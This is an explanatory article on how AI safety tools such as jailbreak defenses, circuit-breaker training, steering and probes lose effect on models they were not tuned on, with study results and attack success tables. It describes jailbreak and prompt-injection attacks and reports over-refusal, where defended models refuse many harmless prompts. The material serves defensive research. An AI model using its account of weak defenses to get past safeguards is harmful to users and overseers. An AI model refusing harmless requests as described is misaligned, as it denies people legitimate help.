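# Overfitting of AI safety tools to the model they were developed on

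## What does it mean for a safety tool to overfit to one model?

DoLa is a decoding method, a way of picking a language model's next word. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reported in *DoLa* that it made Meta's Llama 1 models clearly more factual. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on ten models from seven families and found almost no gain on most models other than Llama 1.

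In statistics, a procedure overfits when it adapts to accidents of the sample behind it and so does worse on anything else. A safety tool can overfit to a model in the same way. Its developers design it, adjust it and test it on one language model, and it then works worse on others, or fails. Working on one model is common practice. According to Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, developers design and validate most jailbreak defenses on a single model. (A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a harmful request.)

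### Models, tools and measures

A language model is a program that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text from everything before it. Each of its layers transforms a long list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below, and the model turns the last list into a probability for every word or fragment in its vocabulary. The smallest Llama 1 model has 32 layers and the largest has 80, so layer 16 is halfway through the smallest model but a fifth of the way through the largest. Models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5, form a model family.

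The development model is the model that developers use to design, train or tune a tool. A target model is a model that someone later applies the tool to, and transfer is how well the tool works on that model. A held-out model is one that the developers kept out of every design and tuning decision and used only for the final test.

The tools differ in how directly they interact with the model. Prompt-based defenses add text to the model's input. Safety training changes the model's parameters so that it refuses harmful requests. Steering, which here includes DoLa, changes a model's behavior while it runs by altering its activations or its layer-by-layer predictions. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, for instance to detect deception. A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. "Monitor" is a broad term for any system that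 reads a model's reasoning, outputs or actions and flags problems.

For defenses, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, usually disguised, that a model answers. Helm and colleagues used two judges to decide what counted as an answer. One counted an attack as successful if the response had at least ten characters and none of 30 refusal phrases. The other, a language model, gave lower rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs can be compared only if both are valid estimates of the same kind of quantity. An attacker who may try many times and keep the best result will look stronger than one with a single try. The origin of the attacks also matters when comparing models, because attacks optimized against the development model may be weaker on the target, making the target look safer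 with or without the tool.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR needs to be read alongside over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programming question that sounds violent. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), two training methods reached comparable ASRs, but on 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, one model refused 66 percent and the other 99 percent. The untreated model refused 53 percent. Helm and colleagues' own defense places a worked example of a refusal before each prompt. It cut the share of harmless prompts that models answered from 73 to 41 percent, as scored by the keyword judge.

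Detectors such as probes and monitors need different measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (P, the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (R, the share of real cases that the detector flags) as 2PR/(P + R). Reporting only AUROC can hide a failure on a new model, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a probe's scores all shift upward by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set on the old model now flags far too many negative cases and F1 falls.

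### What carries over: artifact, settings or recipe

"The tool transfers" can mean three things, depending on whether someone moves the artifact, the settings, or the recipe to the new model. The artifact is the finished tool. The settings are the choices that developers make by trial and error. The recipe is the procedure for building the tool from scratch for a given model.

| Tool | Artifact | Settings | Recipe |
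|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | the wording | number and position of examples | the search for a good wording |
| Safety training | the trained parameters | training steps, learning rate | the training data and procedure |
| Steering vector | the vector | layer, strength | the extraction of a vector from activations |
| Probe | the trained classifier | layer, threshold | the labeled texts and the fitting procedure |
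| Guard model | the trained model | alarm threshold | the training data and procedure |

Anyone can paste a defensive prompt into another model. A steering vector has one entry per activation, so it does not fit a model with wider layers. For such tools, usually only the settings and the procedure for building them can be reused. A claim that a probing method "works on five models" therefore tends to mean that the procedure worked when repeated on each model. The same claim about a prompt tends to mean that the same prompt worked on all five, which is a much harder test.

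*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between reusing an artifact and rerunning the recipe that produced it, using agents that repair security flaws in software. The artifact is a harness, which is the instructions, tools, memory and limits that turn a model into an agent. The recipe is an automated loop that builds a harness for a given model by studying that model's failed and successful attempts. With a plain harness, Google's Gemma-4-31B repaired 45.5 percent of the flaws in one benchmark. The harness built for it added 32.2 percentage points, while one built for another model added 24.5. In a different pairing, the borrowed harness lowered the success rate by 12.2 points. This is unsurprising, because the models fail in different ways. Gemma-4-31B often repeated the same command until it ran out of steps, while the smaller Gemma-4-E4B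 gave up after a median of 16 steps, so a device that interrupts repeated commands would do little for the smaller model.

### Splitting the loss into two gaps

When a tool does worse on a target, some of the loss may come from stale settings and some from the method itself. Let S(s, m) be the tool's score on model m with settings s, where higher is better. Tuning on the development model d gives the settings s_d, and tuning on the target t gives s_t. Then:

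S(s_d, d) − S(s_d, t) = [S(s_d, d) − S(s_t, t)] + [S(s_t, t) − S(s_d, t)]

The left side is the total loss from moving the tool with its old settings. The equation always holds because the two S(s_t, t) terms cancel. The difference S(s_d, d) − S(s_t, t) is the method gap, the shortfall that remains after retuning. The difference S(s_t, t) − S(s_d, t) is the tuning gap, the performance lost because the settings came from another model. If the artifact cannot be moved, S(s_d, t) refers to a version rebuilt on t that keeps only the settings from d.

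Suppose a defense cuts ASR by 40 points on d, by only 10 points on t with the same settings, and by 25 points on t after retuning. The 30-point loss splits into a method gap of 40 − 25 = 15 and a tuning gap of 25 − 10 = 15. A team with access to t and some labeled data can recover the tuning gap, but adjusting the same settings cannot close the method gap.

Earlier machine learning research defined quantities similar to the tuning gap. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) defined the gain from tuning an algorithm's settings over leaving them at their defaults. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) measured "tuning risk", the loss from fixing one setting at a default while tuning the rest. It derived the default for each of 59 datasets from the other datasets only, which is close to the situation here, with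 datasets in place of models. For some settings the default did about as well as tuning, and sometimes it beat a short search. So the tuning gap can be zero, or even negative if someone retunes on too little data and picks a worse setting than the inherited one.

Da Silva and colleagues provide a real case with function vectors, which are steering vectors meant to make a model perform a task without the usual worked examples in its prompt. They counted how often a vector recovered at least 90 percent of the model's score with five worked examples. This happened in 20 percent of model-task combinations at the original default settings, and in 52 percent after a wide search over settings. Stale settings therefore explain many of the failures, though 52 percent is probably generous because they took the best result over all settings for each combination. The other 48 percent fell short even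 after the search. The weak DoLa results also come after retuning for each model, which points to a method gap.

### New data and easy targets

A tool can also fail on the model it was developed on when the attacks, tasks or texts change, which is a separate problem that needs its own test. For example, *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tests defenses for AI agents that use software tools. It set up each defense on 55 tasks in a file system, then tested it without further adaptation in eight other settings, such as a database, a code-hosting site and a shop. The proposed defense kept the attack success rate at or below 13.3 percent in all of them, compared with overall rates of 41.0 to 63.4 percent for unprotected agents. This is good evidence about how the defense handles new tools and tasks, but it doesn't show whether a defense set up on one model would protect another.

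Overfitting to a model is easy to confuse with overfitting to data, because the best settings can change when only the data changes. Chuang and colleagues tested a simplified DoLa that always contrasts the final layer with one fixed earlier layer. On one random sample of math word problems, the best choice for the smallest Llama 1 model was the 10th layer. On a second sample from the same collection, the best choice was the 2nd layer, and using the 10th hurt performance. If each sample had been used to tune a different model, the change would have looked like a difference between models. A fair estimate of the tuning gap requires using the same data for both models and, ideally, checking how much the best setting for one model varies between samples.

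Some target models also have little left to fix. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), 443 harmful prompts got through on Mistral-7B-Instruct and far fewer on the two other models tested. A defense can't block more attacks than would succeed without it. For example, a hypothetical defense might lower the attack success rate from 80 to 40 percent on one model and from 12 to 2 percent on another. Its effect in percentage points is three quarters smaller on the second model (10 against 40), yet it stops half of the successful attacks on the first model and five sixths on the second. Each model's attack success rate without the defense shows which reading is right. A lack of room to improve doesn't explain DoLa's results, because without DoLa the models picked the correct answer only 23 to 44 percent of the time on the main truthfulness test.

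### How repeated choices inflate the score

A developer can overfit a tool to one model without acting in bad faith. They might try a steering vector at layer 12, see a weak effect, move to layer 16, double the strength and reword two prompts that the model misread. Each step is sensible, but each depends on how this one model responded. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes the same problem in psychology. A researcher who runs only one analysis may still mislead, because different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. Gelman and Loken stopped using the word "fishing" because people who know they did not fish conclude that they have avoided the problem.

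Developers usually keep some data aside to check their work, but the check loses its independence once its results guide the next choice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) make this point in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* and name the tuning of settings as a prominent example. If a developer fixes k candidates in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each candidate may depend on earlier results, the worst case grows as √(k / n), as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains. With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, the error is about 7 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

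Overfitting is usually milder in practice than in the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Scores generally dropped, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, and the researchers saw little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed large collections of tuning runs and found no such overfitting in about 60 percent of them. In about 10 percent, however, the setting chosen by tuning did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

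Safety researchers often choose among many candidates using few test cases. Helm and colleagues chose each model's defense from 220 candidates by its attack success rate on 99 attacks. If all 220 let through 30 percent of attacks in the long run and their errors were independent, the luckiest would still let through only about 17 percent of the 99. Real candidates face the same 99 attacks, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller, but it is in the same direction. Helm and colleagues scored the transferred defenses on 550 attacks, and Lbath and colleagues rerun every winning harness on fresh attempts before accepting it.

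This kind of luck also distorts the two gaps. Suppose the 40-point cut in the invented example was measured on the same prompts that guided the tuning, and fresh prompts on d would show a 34-point cut. The method gap is then 9 points instead of 15, because the other 6 points came from reusing the tuning prompts and were not a real improvement on any model.

Testing on fresh prompts removes gains that came from luck, but tuning also favors settings that exploit real peculiarities of the development model, such as the layer where it happens to represent a concept or a phrase that its training taught it to obey. These gains are real on d and persist on any number of new prompts. The reassuring results on image collections don't address this problem, because those tests used new images but did not measure what happens when the model changes. A developer who works on one model has a sample of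 one model, so only a test on another can show whether the gains depend on the first model's peculiarities.

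## Do prompt-based jailbreak defenses work on models they were not tuned on?

Prompt-based jailbreak defenses mostly work on models they were not tuned on, but the benefit varies widely between models, and the extra gain from tuning the prompt on one model often does not carry over to others. These defenses are the easiest safety tools to test for transfer, because moving one to a new model only requires copying and pasting text.

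The simplest prompt-based defense is a safety reminder, a sentence or two around the user's request telling the model to answer responsibly. Another defense places an example before the request, usually a harmful question followed by a refusal, for the model to imitate. Paraphrasing rewrites the request before the model reads it, to try to remove any trick hidden in the wording. Optimized defenses replace the human-written reminder with a string that a search algorithm finds and that often looks like gibberish.

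Every chat model accepts text, so a developer can apply all of these defenses without access to the model's internals. However, two of them change slightly when applied to a new model. Paraphrasing needs a model to rewrite the input, and if the protected model does this itself, changing the protected model also changes the paraphraser. The search for an optimized string works on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and a model with a different vocabulary splits the same string into different tokens.

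### Optimized defensive prompts

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) used Llama-2-7B to search for a 20-token suffix that defends against jailbreaks. Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), repeatedly picks the jailbreak most likely to make the model comply despite the current suffix, then tries replacing single tokens in the suffix and keeps the replacement that makes a refusal most probable. After 500 rounds of replacements, Zhou and colleagues added the suffix, unchanged, to the prompts of five other models.

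The first results looked excellent. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, they tried PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Its ASR fell from 82 to 16 percent on Vicuna-13B and from 50 to 6 percent on GPT-4. On HarmBench, a larger set with four attacks that the search had not used, the gains were much smaller:

| Model | Average ASR without RPO (%) | With RPO (%) | Share of successful attacks stopped (%) |
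|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (development model) | 9.7 | 3.2 | 67 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48.0 | 29.6 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2 | 18.5 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 19.2 | 15.7 | 18 |

In relative terms, the suffix worked best on the model it was developed on. Even these averages overstate how well it transferred to the GPT models, because most of the gain there came from GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string to the request. GCG strings are fragile, and in the JailbreakBench comparison GCG never succeeded more than 7 percent of the time against any model with any defense. Without GCG, the suffix lowered the HarmBench average only from 24.1 to 20.3 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 18.6 to 17.0 percent on GPT-4.

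Some of this has causes other than overfitting to a model. PAIR was one of the attacks used in the search, yet on HarmBench its success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8 to 31.2 percent. The attack and the model are the same as in the JailbreakBench test, so the difference must come from the requests, the judge or the details of the setup.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, ran a similar search for a 15-token prefix, with an added term that rewards normal answers to harmless questions. They built prefixes on four open models and tested each prefix on all four. Every prefix lowered the attack success rate on every model, and each model did best with its own. Prefixes transferred better between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which come from the same developer. A prefix built on another model sometimes worked almost as well as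 the model's own. The Llama-3-8B prefix cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92 to 2 percent, while Vicuna's own prefix cut it to 1 percent.

The parameters of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are secret, so Mo and colleagues optimized one prefix for both on two Vicuna models at once. The prefix reduced the average attack success rate across five attacks from 42.2 to 2.6 percent on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2 to 0.8 percent on GPT-4. It transferred better than RPO did on HarmBench, but two of the five attacks used strings that were also optimized on Vicuna models. A defense tuned on Vicuna may be unusually good at stopping attacks tuned on Vicuna, even when both are used on a different model.

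*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) later retested the RPO suffix on models much less like those it was tuned on. It used the suffix as a baseline on three diffusion language models, which start from a response made entirely of blanks and fill in many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Another baseline was a plain reminder that begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT". The last three columns give the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each model refused.

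| Model | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, RPO suffix (%) | ASR, reminder (%) | Harmless refused, no defense (%) | Harmless refused, RPO suffix (%) | Harmless refused, reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.3 | 43.5 | 28.4 | 12.2 | 28.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 61.1 | 42.5 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 28.3 | 20.6 |
| Dream-7B | 44.3 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 28.3 | 58.0 | 27.5 |

RPO's optimized suffix still helped on three diffusion models, a kind of model not used in its search. But an ordinary one-sentence reminder, written for ChatGPT and not tuned on any of the three, stopped more attacks on all of them and caused fewer needless refusals. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had presented RPO as the strongest defense on nearly every model they tried, but they did not compare it with this reminder. The retest used nine attacks, some of which exist only for diffusion models. Neither defense did much against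 the one that hides blanks in the prompt.

Optimized text can also fail on a model closely related to the one it was developed on. *AEGIS* (2025) tuned an instruction for detecting prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. The instruction caught 84 percent of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the model it was tuned on. Unchanged, it caught 15 percent on GPT-4.1-nano, 98 percent on Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and 39 percent on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It worked well only on the stronger of the two models from each provider. The starting instruction already caught 62 percent on Gemini-2.5-flash, against 8 percent on GPT-4.1-mini, so much of the high score on Gemini-2.5-flash did not come from the tuning. These figures also leave out false alarms, and an instruction that flagged everything would catch 100 percent of attacks.

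### Hand-written text on different models

A safety reminder is written without a search, but its effect can still vary between models. Mo and colleagues found that a reminder cut the average ASR on Llama-2-7B from 32.6 to 1.4 percent but left it at 70.8 percent on Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna figures with and without the reminder match exactly on all five attacks, which is odd for separate runs and may point to a fault in the test. But a real difference between the models is plausible if a reminder can only strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna responded less to their suffix on some attacks because it had little safety training.

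Current models also differ, in ways that are harder to predict. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) studied tasks that a model can complete only by writing harmful text, such as filling in test data for a toxicity filter. A generic instruction to check each request for harm cut the rate of unsafe responses from 58.7 to 25.7 percent on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the rate rose slightly, from 90.7 to 91.3 percent.

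Pan and colleagues then wrote a more specific prompt. It permits the model to fail the task, tells it to output "Refused." and orders it to leave every placeholder in the test data as it is. This prompt brought the unsafe rate down to 0 percent on GPT-5.2 and 26.7 percent on MiniMax M2.7, with the other five models in between. To find out which instructions mattered, they removed them one at a time on three models. Two of the models gave opposite answers:

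| Version of the prompt | Unsafe on Grok 4.1 Fast (%) | Unsafe on Kimi K2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Full prompt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Without "Refused." | 81.7 | 2.7 |
| Without the placeholder rule | 3.0 | 23.3 |

A developer who worked only on Kimi and trimmed whatever seemed useless would have removed the instruction to output "Refused." This would not have hurt results on Kimi, but the shortened prompt would have been almost completely ineffective on Grok. A developer working only on Grok would have dropped the placeholder rule, and Kimi would then have given nearly eight times as many unsafe responses. Each decision is reasonable given the evidence from one model. The full prompt does well on both models partly because it contains instructions that would seem redundant if tested on only one of them.

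The choice between two defenses can also depend on the model used to test them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares a reminder with a more elaborate defense in which the protected model also checks its own output. Against attackers who adapt their prompts, the elaborate defense beat the reminder by 15.3 percentage points on a Qwen model. On Llama-3.1-8B its lead was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance, so a developer who tested only on that model might reasonably have kept the reminder.

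Paraphrasing produced the largest contrast between models, though the evidence is thin. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven open models but tested defenses on only two, with 20 prompts each. Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 45 to 5 percent on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 50 to 60 percent on Mistral-7B, a difference of two successful attacks (from 10 to 12). A reminder cut the rate by 40 points on both models.

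The rise on Mistral is not meaningful by itself, since two prompts could easily flip by chance. The contrast between a 40-point fall and no fall is harder to attribute to chance, but the scoring was poor. The judge looked for refusal phrases and recognized only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals containing "can’t" with a curly apostrophe as successful attacks. Across the wider experiment, at least 49 of these errors came from Llama-3.1-8B, which makes its 45 percent baseline doubtful. Each model also paraphrased its own input, so Mistral may be worse at paraphrasing. Niloy and Rahaman call their defense results provisional.

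Larger tests support the milder claim that paraphrasing helps some models more than others. In Zhou and colleagues' JailbreakBench comparison, paraphrasing cut PAIR's success rate from 68 to 13 percent on a Qwen model but only from 50 to 35 percent on GPT-4. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses on 49 models and used Llama-3.1-8B as the helper model throughout, which removes differences in paraphrasing skill. Paraphrasing was among the most robust defenses, and defenses generally cut attack success rates by about a third to a half. Small open models gained more than large proprietary ones, in part because the proprietary models had less room to improve. Under 3 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o with no defense.

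### One example refusal on 82 models

Helm and colleagues used 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to study which models can share a defense, which none of the studies above was designed to explain. Their defense places an example refusal before each prompt. They prepared 220 candidate examples, 20 for each of 11 categories of harm, using real refusals from five models on which attacks rarely succeeded. They took 100 of the examples from Claude 3 Haiku because its refusals tend to include a reason.

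For each of 23 development models, Helm and colleagues picked the example that gave the lowest attack success rate, then tried it on 30 randomly chosen target models. The main analysis covers the 51 targets that received examples from at least three development models. The experiment took about 1.5 million model calls and cost about $1,000.

#### Measuring how alike two models are

Helm and colleagues expected a defense to transfer best between models that behave alike. Their measure of behavioral distance needs only the models' responses, so it also works for models whose parameters are secret:

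1. **Embed.** Give every model the same m prompts. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar responses.
2. **Average.** For model i and prompt j, average the lists over repeated responses. Call the result μ_ij. Helm and colleagues collected one response per model and prompt, so here there was nothing to average.
3. **Compare.** Take the distance between two models' lists for each prompt and combine the distances over all prompts: D(i, k) = √[(1/m) Σ_j ‖μ_ij − μ_kj‖²]. If two models' responses lie 0.3 apart on one prompt and 0.4 apart on another, D = √[(0.09 + 0.16)/2] ≈ 0.35.
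4. **Reduce dimensions.** Place each model as a point in a space with few dimensions so that the distances between points match D as closely as possible. This standard technique, multidimensional scaling, produces a map on which similar models sit close together.

The development model nearest to a target is then the one with the closest point on the map, or the one with the smallest D if the last step is skipped.

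#### Which defenses transferred

Defenses worked less well the farther the target model was from the development model. Helm and colleagues sorted the pairs of development and target models into ten bins by distance and calculated the average fall in ASR for each bin. The Spearman correlation between distance and average fall was −0.88 under the keyword judge and −0.82 under the language-model judge, where −1 would mean that the fall always shrinks as distance grows. However, averaging within bins removes most of the scatter, so these correlations do not mean that distance predicts the fall well for any single pair.

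Thirty targets had a development model from the same provider. On these targets, a same-provider defense did no better than one from a random development model under the keyword judge. The defense from the nearest model cut ASR by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for the same-provider defense. Under the language-model judge, the difference was much smaller, at 22.1 versus 21.2 points.

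A provider is a broader category than a model family, which may explain why a model's provider predicts so little. OpenAI's models in the study range from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model o1. When Helm and colleagues grouped all 82 models by distance, o1 and o4-mini were grouped with reasoning models from Nvidia, Qwen and DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a group of three with models from Zhipu and Inflection. The study therefore doesn't rule out good transfer within a narrow family such as Llama 3.

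The two main findings also rest on different versions of the distance. The correlation of −0.88 uses D directly, while the 32.7-point result uses a two-dimensional map. Helm and colleagues chose this map by cross-validation, picking the version that worked best on the other targets and applying it to the one left out. On that map the correlation is only −0.44, which could be due to chance. The advantage of the nearest model over a random one is more robust, since it appeared in all seven versions of the distance they tried, under both judges.

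#### How much the tuning was worth

The most informative comparison for overfitting is with no tuning at all. Helm and colleagues also gave each target five examples drawn at random from the 220. On the 30 targets, examples tuned on a random development model did no better than these untuned ones under the keyword judge, and slightly better under the language-model judge. So example refusals transfer well as a type of defense, but the benefit of choosing the best of the 220 on another model mostly disappears.

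Choosing the development models well recovers some of the lost protection. Helm and colleagues used k-medoids, which picks k representative models to minimize the total distance from every model to its nearest representative. They used three representatives and gave each target the defense tuned on the nearest one. With three rounds of tuning instead of 23, they obtained 93 percent of the ASR reduction that all 23 development models gave, or 99 percent under the language-model judge. These figures come from only the 15 targets that had received every development model's defense.

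On the same 15 targets, using the single best example for every model took even less effort than borrowing from the nearest of 23 models and worked just as well. It cut ASR by 28.2 points, against 27.6 for borrowing, and both methods cut it by 15.0 points under the language-model judge. One example was the best choice for about 40 percent of target models. Helm and colleagues identified the best example only in hindsight, so a developer could not have known which one to use, but testing the candidates on several models and keeping the one with the best average might well have found it. They conclude that better examples matter more than better matching of models.

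A repeat of the experiment used 100 versions of one model, Gemma 3 4B, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. Tuned examples beat random ones on 91 percent of targets, and tuning selected the same example for 10 of the 21 development versions. These results would be expected if tuning exploits traits of the underlying model, which all 100 versions share. But this experiment used the same 99 attacks for tuning and testing, so some of the advantage may come from fitting those attacks.

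The 82-model experiment used no system prompt, but deployed models usually have one, and it can change whether adding examples helps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added examples to two kinds of safety prompt. The examples raised the rate of safe responses by 2.0 percent on average with prompts that describe a role ("You are a safe AI assistant"), but lowered it by 6.6 percent with prompts that set a task ("Generate safe responses"). An example refusal that helps a model with no system prompt could therefore make a product less safe if its system prompt sets a task.

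#### The cost in harmless requests

Most of the benefit in Helm and colleagues' study may come from models becoming more reluctant to answer. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73 to 41 percent under the keyword judge and from 68 to 47 percent under the language-model judge. For 11 development models, Helm and colleagues subtracted this loss from the fall in ASR on attacks not used in tuning. The net gain was close to zero, at +0.02 under one judge and −0.02 under the other.

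Subtracting refused harmless requests from blocked attacks treats the two as equally important. A service that handles dangerous material might accept that weighting, but most would not, since nearly all of their requests are harmless. Over-refusal also makes the transfer results harder to interpret. Nearly any model refuses more after reading a refusal, so a defense that works this way will seem to transfer well even if it doesn't help the target model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Over-refusal was about the same whether the example came from the nearest model, a model from the same provider or a random model.

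## Do safety training methods developed on one model work on others?

Safety training methods often work on models other than the ones they were developed on, but some need new settings for each model, and some have failed on particular models even after a short search for better settings.

Safety training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its computations. These parameters fit only that model, so a team that adopts a published method has to repeat the training on its own model. Each test of whether a method transfers therefore requires a new training run, which is probably one reason most tests cover only a few models.

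### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety fine-tuning trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes refusals more probable. The model can still produce the harmful text, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can elicit it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training that scrambles the activations that accompany harmful text, so that a model that starts to write such text soon produces nonsense.

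The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful responses, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations that the model should go on handling as before. At each training step, the procedure runs the model and a frozen copy of the original on both sets and compares their activations at a few chosen layers, called the target layers:

1. On a harmful text, let h be the original model's activations and h′ those of the model in training. The scrambling loss is L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)). The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns h′ away from h until they are at right angles.
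2. On a harmless text, the retain loss is L_r = ‖h − h′‖, the distance between the two lists. Keeping it small preserves the model's normal behavior.
3. Training minimizes c_s L_s + c_r L_r. At step t of T, the weights are c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T.

With T = 150 and α = 10, the weight on scrambling falls from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on retaining rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. A developer has to choose α, T, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the target layers.

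Zou and colleagues used target layers 10 and 20 and 150 training steps on both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They changed only α, which was 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. The average attack success rate across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama-3. Over-refusal on real user requests rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama-3.

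The transfer looks nearly perfect partly because both models have 32 layers, which puts layer 10 at the same relative depth in each. Zou and colleagues also changed the training data for Llama-3. It already refused most harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful response was a poor way to evoke the activations that the training is meant to scramble. They deleted the requests and kept the responses. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's existing habit of refusing. For a model that adds image input to Mistral-7B, they also changed the settings, targeting only layer 16.

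### Why circuit breakers need retuning

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared circuit breakers with ordinary fine-tuning on three model families. They wanted a model to answer only one kind of request, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and refuse everything else. For ordinary fine-tuning, they trained the model to answer every off-topic request with "I cannot answer that." For circuit breakers, they used off-topic requests in place of the usual harmful texts.

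Both methods could work on all three model families, but circuit breakers were much harder to tune. The best target layers and α depended on the model, and small differences in the number of training steps caused large swings in performance. Yunis and colleagues were not surprised that the best layers varied, since different models may represent the relevant patterns at different depths. They found the sensitivity to step count strange because ordinary fine-tuning did not show it.

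The schedule may be part of the explanation. The weights c_s and c_r depend on t/T, so changing T alters the balance between scrambling and retaining throughout the run, and a 128-step run differs from the first half of a 256-step run. The objective is also looser than in ordinary fine-tuning, where a target such as "I cannot answer that." is the same for any model. Here the new activations must be at right angles to the model's old activations at layer 10. Those old activations are specific to each model, and many different sets of new activations meet the requirement.

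Much of a circuit breaker's failure on a new model may be a tuning gap, which a search over layers and step counts could close. Yunis and colleagues still advise starting with simpler methods unless the training examples lack variety. Circuit breakers did better than fine-tuning when the off-topic examples covered few kinds of task, and they were more robust to adversarial prompts.

The best settings could vary less between models for harmful content, since refusing bomb instructions is a different problem from refusing a cake recipe. Yunis and colleagues also plot the effect of target layers only for Llama-3.1-8B and the effect of step count only for IBM's Granite-7B. Their statement that the best settings differ between models therefore rests more on their experience of tuning than on a side-by-side comparison.

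### The same defenses on six families

A larger comparison appeared in September 2026. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, trained six existing defenses on models from six families as baselines for a defense of their own. For each pair of defense and model, they tuned as follows:

1. They trained three versions, varying the one or two settings that the defense's original paper treats as most important, and kept the version with the lowest ASR.
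2. If more than 50 percent of attacks still succeeded, they trained again with about twice as many steps. This usually helped little or not at all.
3. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to propose new settings, given the original paper and the results so far. Its proposals never beat the best earlier version.

They report four of the defenses on five of the families. For Llama-3, they used public models to which others had already applied the defenses. RepBend adds terms to an objective like that of circuit breakers. LAT and ReFAT disturb a model's activations while training it to behave safely. The table gives the ASR in percent for the study's main attack. "Broken" marks models that scored below 3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which the untreated models scored 6.8 to 8.4.

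| Model | No defense | Circuit breakers | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (released models) | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (broken) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 (broken) | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 4.2 | 57.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 59.2 | 52.9 (broken) |

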